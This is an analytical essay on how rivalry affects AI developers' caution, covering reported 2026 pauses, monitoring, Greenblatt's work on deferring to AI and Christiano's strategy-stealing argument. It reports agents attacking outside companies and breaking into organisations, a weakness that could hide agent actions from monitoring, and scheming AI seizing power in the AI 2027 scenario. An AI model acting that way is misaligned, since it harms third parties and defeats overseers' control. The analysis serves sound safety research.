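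This is the clearest case of a company giving up a commitment to caution because of its rivals. The new condition makes some sense in the race models, where a leader has room to slow down and a competitor close behind it does not. But if two companies with such a policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. The commitment then does not apply in a close race, which is where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger.

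Both Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, nevertheless held back work several times in the following months:

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | An attack by its agents on another company |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
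| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned date in October | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

The first row refers to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Axios reported OpenAI's subsequent pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably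 kept to what it was authorised to do.

These episodes are evidence against the race models' simplest prediction, that each competitor cuts its precautions whenever doing so improves its chance of winning. But most were short, and four of the five came after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, so it might stop for two weeks even if it cared only about profit.

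OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume training in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

This is a small case of relying on AI advice about safety. Engineers can confirm a flaw that an agent reports, so they did not have to trust the agents about the flaws they found. The agents' failure to find further flaws is harder to interpret, because a misaligned agent could find one and not report it. On 22 October two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions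 from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He thought a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

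He proposed three steps, without asking companies to stop training models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two required competitors and governments to act as well.

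Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

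The Chinese reaction had some basis in what Amodei proposed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models, so that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Slowing foreign rivals lets American companies be cautious with less risk of falling behind. If the Chinese government sees these measures as an attack, it will probably be less willing to join the third step.

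On 30 November he went further than the proposal and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay. The company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

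The pause covered only part of Anthropic's work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement a few hours later. They suggested limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that companies could raise as safety methods improved. UA.News' fuller account, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI's researchers also want common rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. The article mentions no delay by OpenAI comparable to Anthropic's six-week delay.

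### What made restraint affordable

An incident was the usual trigger. Incidents also change competitors' calculations by showing that the systems are less reliable than people had assumed. After OpenAI's agents attacked a company outside the test, Amodei argued that every leading developer should behave as if this had happened to it. In the two-state game, a higher estimate of the chance of dishonesty can by itself move both sides from following the AI's advice to checking it. But a bad strategic plan from an oracle may not produce a visible incident until it has done its damage.

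Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can also hold back without having an accident of its own at the time, although the summer's events were still recent. Its competitive position probably helped. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead in September that others would struggle to catch up, and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei defended reasonable precautions partly by arguing that the United States had enough of an advantage. A country that was even with a hostile rival could not make that argument.

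Caution can give a company an advantage when people know about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff pushes companies towards caution, even if competition for customers may push them away from it. The blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates praise safety practices because they want the job, and objects that Anthropic still races to build superintelligence while trying to raise standards.

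This mechanism depends on precautions being visible. An engineer can choose an employer that admits outside evaluators because she can read about them. Governments don't publish how carefully they review their oracles' advice, so she could not choose between them on that basis, and officials seldom have another government to work for.

Within days, OpenAI matched another company's promise to admit evaluators. Admitting them does little to slow a company down, and outsiders can see whether they have arrived, though not how much they are allowed to examine. According to thezvi, neither company fully delivered the employee-like access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect. Competitors that agree to restrict development could also be accused of forming a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be lawful, according to UA.News.

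Amodei therefore wants legislation. One of his proposed rules would bar companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for roughly the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a similar rule, but with a wait of only 14 days. During that time, its researchers may use the new model for work on safety and protection, but not for research to increase capability.

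This measure comes closer than any other by an AI company to checking an oracle before following it. For a fixed time, Anthropic does not use what may be its best research adviser on the most consequential questions. The loss may be modest. If a new model made capability research 20 per cent faster (an invented figure), going without it for 14 days would lose about three days of work at the old speed, and going without it for 90 days would lose 18.

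The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is also rare evidence of how much less caution a company will adopt alone than its leader would accept for everyone. The Global News report, which comes from Reuters, attributes the shorter period to the need to balance safety against investors who want new models quickly, but this is the reporter's interpretation. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

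It is uncertain how much any of this restraint cost. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, and UA.News reports that its shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not panic, though the rise may also reflect an analyst's recommendation that day and the shares' addition to a major index. The same article cites an estimate that a pause lasting beyond January might not affect the company until the second half of 2027.

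Some observers think the companies benefit from slowing down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that investors would welcome a pause. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. If they are right, the pauses are weaker evidence of whether people stay cautious when caution puts them at a disadvantage. A state that delays a war plan for review would have no comparable saving.

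Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The delay, even if it was expensive, lasted only six weeks, less than an eighth of a year.

### How far Anthropic relies on Claude

AI companies also take advice from their own systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Human researchers still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this figure, so the figure is partly an AI system's unverified assessment of its own importance.

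METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more restrained account after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found researchers still in control and using AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

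METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models.

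In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast, because a programmer who finishes a task sooner may still have to wait for an experiment to run or a colleague to decide. But if researchers believe the figure, that belief will affect how readily they take the model's suggestions.

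At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a complete stop of six weeks would give up as much progress as a stop of about 11 weeks would have before. A careful company that discounts its AI's advice therefore loses more progress as the AI becomes more useful, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts.

Relying on Claude for research differs from relying on an oracle for strategy, such as a government's war plan, because much of the research can be tested. If a model suggests a change to the training code, engineers can run the new version and compare the scores. The acceleration METR measured also concerns tasks with clear answers, where such comparisons work best.

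Some research advice is harder to test. A model that helped to choose its successor's training data could pass on an unwanted goal without lowering any score, and people might not notice for several model generations. Amodei's concern that AI-driven progress could move faster than humans can understand it applies most strongly to such work. The published figures do not separate suggestions that staff tested from those they accepted on trust, so the 26 per cent cannot be used to measure overtrust.

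Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company explained that the details could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's acceleration would give rivals a plan for going faster.

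His argument may well be correct, but the public is still relying on METR's judgement, much as a government relies on an oracle's. METR at least has no stake in Anthropic's success and saw the evidence itself, although its researchers were unsure how to interpret some of it.

The public version of an earlier Anthropic document left out some of the company's uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

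The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety rules refer to the speed of research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Until outsiders can see the same figures, Anthropic itself judges how far it relies on its models and whether that reliance calls for more caution, and competition gives it a commercial reason to decide that it does not.

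## Expert arguments, scenarios and surveys

Anthropic's researchers still supervise the models that help them. Some AI safety researchers have considered what happens if that supervision slows people down so much that they have to give it up. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that as AI systems become more capable, people will find it increasingly hard to compete without deferring to them on more and more decisions.

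Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean more than taking advice. When people defer fully, AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. People could not rely on stopping these systems if they turned out to be hostile. Greenblatt suggests that developers might keep the highest strategic decisions and only take AI advice on them. Leaders who cannot judge the advice would still depend on it, and Greenblatt is not sure that this arrangement would notably lower the standard the AI has to meet.

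### What supervision costs

Part of the pressure comes from speed. Greenblatt thinks that AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. Human checking would then take up most of a project's time. Suppose a research project would take human experts 20 months. An AI working 30 times as fast would finish it in about 20 days, but people would need three months to check it.

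| | AI works 20 times as fast as people | AI works 500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish without checking | 1 month | About 1 day |
| Time to finish with checking | 4 months | About 3 months |
| Further projects a follower could finish during the check | 3 | 75 |

The two speeds come from a comparison by Greenblatt, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. The check takes three months in both columns, but it means 25 times as much lost work with the faster AI.

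This calculation suits work that an AI can do entirely on computers, such as software research, but it is less suited to most of what states do. A plan to build a fleet has to wait for shipyards however quickly the oracle wrote it, so a three-month review may delay the fleet by only three months.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains, so firms that keep strict human oversight may eventually be unable to compete. Taxes and safety rules for human staff add to this pressure, because employers face few such costs for AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would worsen the shortage of reviewers that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts.

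Even with honest AI, every firm could receive advice that raised its profits while people as a whole lost their influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for their prediction but do not measure what oversight costs. The outcome also depends on how much oversight saves. If an hour of review usually prevents a mistake that would cost more than the review, firms that keep their reviewers will have lower costs.

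### The deference-goodness tax

Greenblatt thinks that if developers have very little time, their best strategy is probably to defer fully to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. He doesn't argue for this view in the post. He also warns that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and that gaining more time for safety work would be much better.

Greenblatt prefers weaker systems mainly because they are less likely to be schemers, meaning AIs that pretend to share their users' goals while pursuing their own. They are also easier to oversee and would find it harder to seize power if they turned out to be hostile. Their first task would be to make the next generation of AI more trustworthy. If each generation does this well enough, the process sustains itself, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists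 but does not know how hard it is to reach.

Staying in the basin takes work beyond making AI more capable. Greenblatt calls the ratio of this extra work to capability work the deference-goodness tax. He thinks the extra work could be negligible or ten times the capability work. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to reach some level of capability. With a tax of 25 per cent, reaching it safely takes 15 months, so the developer needs a three-month lead over a rival that skips the extra work. If the extra work is ten times the capability work, reaching it safely takes 11 years.

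The deference-goodness tax, unlike the discounting tax, falls on a user who has decided to follow the AI and wants later advice from it and its successors to stay sound. A perfect honesty test would remove the discounting tax but leave much of the deference-goodness tax, because an honest AI can still have poor judgement. A reckless state avoids both taxes by accepting the danger.

Both taxes use up the same lead over rivals. If a state is four months ahead and spends three of them checking its oracle, only one month remains for the AI's own safety work. Greenblatt would spend most of the lead before deferring and keep some for afterwards. He tentatively guesses that AI systems given a good start and about a month's lead would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks.

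That guess is of little use for judging an oracle of unknown honesty, because Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming. If a state put the chance that its AI was not scheming at 70 per cent, and the chance of success in that case at 90 per cent, the chance of both would be 63 per cent.

Greenblatt says that whether a developer defers to an AI should depend on the alternatives as well as on the AI. If time is short enough, he writes, deferring could make sense as a last resort even when the AI is probably scheming. A developer might also defer because it expects the next company in line to do worse. Deferring in such cases is extreme overtrust, and the reasoning is the same as for following a suspect adviser in a lost chess position.

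Rivalry can also make leaders ignore an AI that tells them to wait. Greenblatt worries that a company might reject advice to slow down, perhaps because its leaders think the AI is biased towards safety. His example is a leader who would prefer a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence, with a 30 per cent chance of an AI takeover, to a 20 per cent chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

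He considers this very reckless, but a leader needs only moderate enmity towards rivals to prefer it. Suppose that the 30 per cent risk applies only if the leader builds a system, and that otherwise a rival builds one safely. The gamble then gives a 63 per cent chance that the leader succeeds safely and a 10 per cent chance that a rival does. The cautious choice gives 20 and 80 per cent. With the values used in the race model, the leader prefers the gamble once enmity is above about 0.39. Such a leader would trust an oracle's advice if it offered a lead, but discount the same oracle's advice to wait.

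### Strategies that people cannot understand

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers whether people with AI on their side could keep up with an AI that pursues its own goals. He starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group used its share as effectively as the AI did, by symmetry each would end up with as much influence as the AI, and people together would keep 99 per cent of the total.

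The strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that wins similar influence. This influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that was available to the opponent.

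Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers failed alignment the most important, because people who can build only misaligned AI may be unable to use it to gain influence for themselves. A state that distrusts its oracle is in a similar position even if the oracle is honest, because it will not fully use the oracle's advice. Its reckless rival then corresponds to the unaligned AI in the argument, at least while the rival's oracle gives good advice.

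Wei Dai, who replied to the post on the AI Alignment Forum, thought that people's limited understanding might be enough to break the symmetry. An unaligned AI could adopt what he called a "cryptic strategy", one that people cannot observe or understand. People whose own AI does only what they can understand cannot use such a strategy, so they fall behind.

Christiano answered that he imagined an aligned AI finding strategies by whatever procedure its unaligned rival had used, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves. The aligned AI would look for resources useful for many purposes. If its users expected the resources that others were gathering to be more valuable, it would serve its users better by gathering those resources too. Dai brought up an earlier design of Christiano's, in which additional AI systems help people judge a proposal as they would if they were as intelligent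 as the system that made it.

Dai replied with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman program can tell that the program is getting the better position and still not know a good move. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another program that plays to win. Christiano had already said he would have little time to continue, and the two did not settle the point in that exchange.

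Christiano's answer works for people who know that their AI is aligned, because they can benefit from a strategy without understanding it. Dai's objection applies to people who don't know whether their AI is aligned and so insist on understanding the strategy. Other AI systems can help them understand it, but then they have to trust those systems. Dai's objection is therefore more relevant to an oracle that may be dishonest. It implies that people who discount the oracle's advice are at a disadvantage, which better explanations may reduce but can't be relied on to remove.

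### Scenarios of a close race

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a future in which AI systems write most code, do most trading and would fight any war that broke out. People in those fields depend on AI to understand what is happening and to advise them on strategy. Leaders in that future would have little choice but to consult AI, though they could still differ in how much they trusted it.

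*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario about this kind of pressure. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up its own research, hoping to beat its American competitors and a Chinese company, DeepCent. The story branches when, after signs that OpenBrain's best system is misaligned, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only about two months behind.

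In the race ending, the committee presses on. Officials come to rely on the advice of a later system, which is also misaligned and uses the contest with China to argue for being given more power. The story ends in human extinction.

In the race ending, an adviser can intensify the rivalry, a possibility that the race models leave out. Those models take each side's beliefs about the other as given, but a government might get its beliefs from its oracle. In a trust dilemma, a dishonest oracle could then win the state's obedience with one false report that the rival had stopped checking. A government can reduce this danger by assigning people who never consult the oracle to estimate how far the rival has gone.

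The story is a detailed conjecture and provides no evidence about how a real committee would decide. Its stated aim is to predict accurately, not to recommend a course of action. But a forecast can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

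Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a slowdown ending, in which the committee holds back. They found it harder to write because they had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. That difficulty reflects their beliefs about such races, and readers with different beliefs could find the slowdown more natural.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives one company a commercial reason for caution, even though companies that slow down lose to domestic competitors. Two leading companies let their AI reason in a form that people cannot read, because this makes it more capable. A third, Elaris Labs, finds that unreadable reasoning makes bad behaviour harder to catch. It values its reputation for reliability, so it keeps its AI's reasoning open to monitoring and tries to make it more efficient. This resembles Amodei's claim that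 safety practices help Anthropic recruit, since both benefits depend on outsiders seeing the precautions.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by the same authors as *AI 2027*, proposes a way to avoid such races. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it depicts a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work. This plan would postpone the problem of advice too advanced for people to check, and might solve it if the alignment work succeeded. It does not require either country to be cautious alone.

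### A survey of 272 experts

A survey can show how widely others share the worries of the few people who write arguments and scenarios. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously and give reasons, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed all of them.

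For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants did this once assuming that companies and governments continued as they were, and again assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

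One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race to develop, deploy and apply AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with two other risks for the highest severity score.

| Risk | Severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
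| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for competitive dynamics is 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, so the exact order of these risks is uncertain. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI ranked only 20th by severity, but eighth when all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own expertise.

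These experts were therefore much more worried about racing than about overreliance. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much overreliance racing would cause, or how anyone should treat a superhuman adviser. An expert who expected rivalry to push governments into following dangerous advice could have counted the harm under competitive dynamics, overreliance, misalignment or several of these.

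The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is one of the largest in the survey. It could mean that the experts considered racing unusually easy to control, although Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall. Either way, the lower figure applies only if companies and governments make the effort, and competition is one reason they might not. The fall shows how much the experts thought restraint would help, but it does not measure how likely they thought restraint was.

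The percentages are also uncertain as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The last round ended before the AI companies' incidents and pauses of 2026, which might have raised or lowered the specialists' estimates.

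### Arguments that caution is affordable

The symmetry argument that Christiano borrowed from Taylor also suggests that a powerful actor may lose very little influence by being cautious. In a hypothetical one-time contest, cautious people gain only 30 per cent as much influence from each unit of resources as a reckless rival, because they refuse to use strategies they don't understand. They end with about 97 per cent of the influence if they start with 99 per cent of the resources, but only 23 per cent if they start with half.

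This defence of caution weakens if the disadvantage compounds. If the reckless side's resources double every year while the cautious side's grow by half, a 99-to-1 lead disappears in about 16 years. The cautious side would have to use those years to find better ways to check AI advice, or to reach an agreement while it was still strong. A state with only a small lead, or none, cannot rely on this defence.

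Another hope is that people can check advice in parts. Greenblatt describes partial deference, in which people trust AI on some tasks and keep control of others. For example, if an AI is safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until a later system earned their trust. A government would then follow its oracle on logistics but not on war, and would lose the benefit of the oracle's advice only on war. Herrmann and colleagues' results on delegation suggest a similar approach.

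Checking the parts of a single plan offers less protection. Suppose reviewers can verify 90 of a plan's 100 parts. If an honest oracle makes one random mistake, the reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. A dishonest oracle that knows what they can verify will put the flaw in one of the other ten parts, or in how the parts fit together, and the reviewers will miss it. Greenblatt also expects that splitting the work of managing AI risk into smaller tasks would work about as well as full deference only if those tasks were still very large.

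Testing the oracle instead of its plan poses a related difficulty, because testers have to show that its good behaviour carries over to questions nobody could check. Greenblatt expects such tests to give developers useful guidance but doubts that they will provide high assurance. Partial checking therefore helps most against honest mistakes and on decisions that a state can separate from one another.

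A cautious state might also hope that a rival's reckless trust will harm mainly the rival. In the two-state game, harm of this kind changed the best reply at some levels of risk. But the harm has to come before the contest ends. A reckless rival with a 2 per cent chance of ruin each year has only an 18 per cent chance of ruin within ten years. A cautious competitor facing many rivals has worse odds, because the others remain when one fails. Out of 50 reckless firms with the same risk, about 41 would still be in business after ten years. The displacement that Kulveit and colleagues predict could therefore happen even if reckless trust was dangerous for each firm.

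Harm from a rival's unchecked advice may also spread beyond the rival. Greenblatt lists misalignment in other people's AI systems among the dangers a developer has to handle, and suggests reducing that danger by publishing and promoting alignment methods. By the same reasoning, a cautious state that finds a faster way to check an oracle's advice has a motive to share it with its rival. This could speed up the rival's checking, and so make the rival less likely to act on a plan that could ruin them both.
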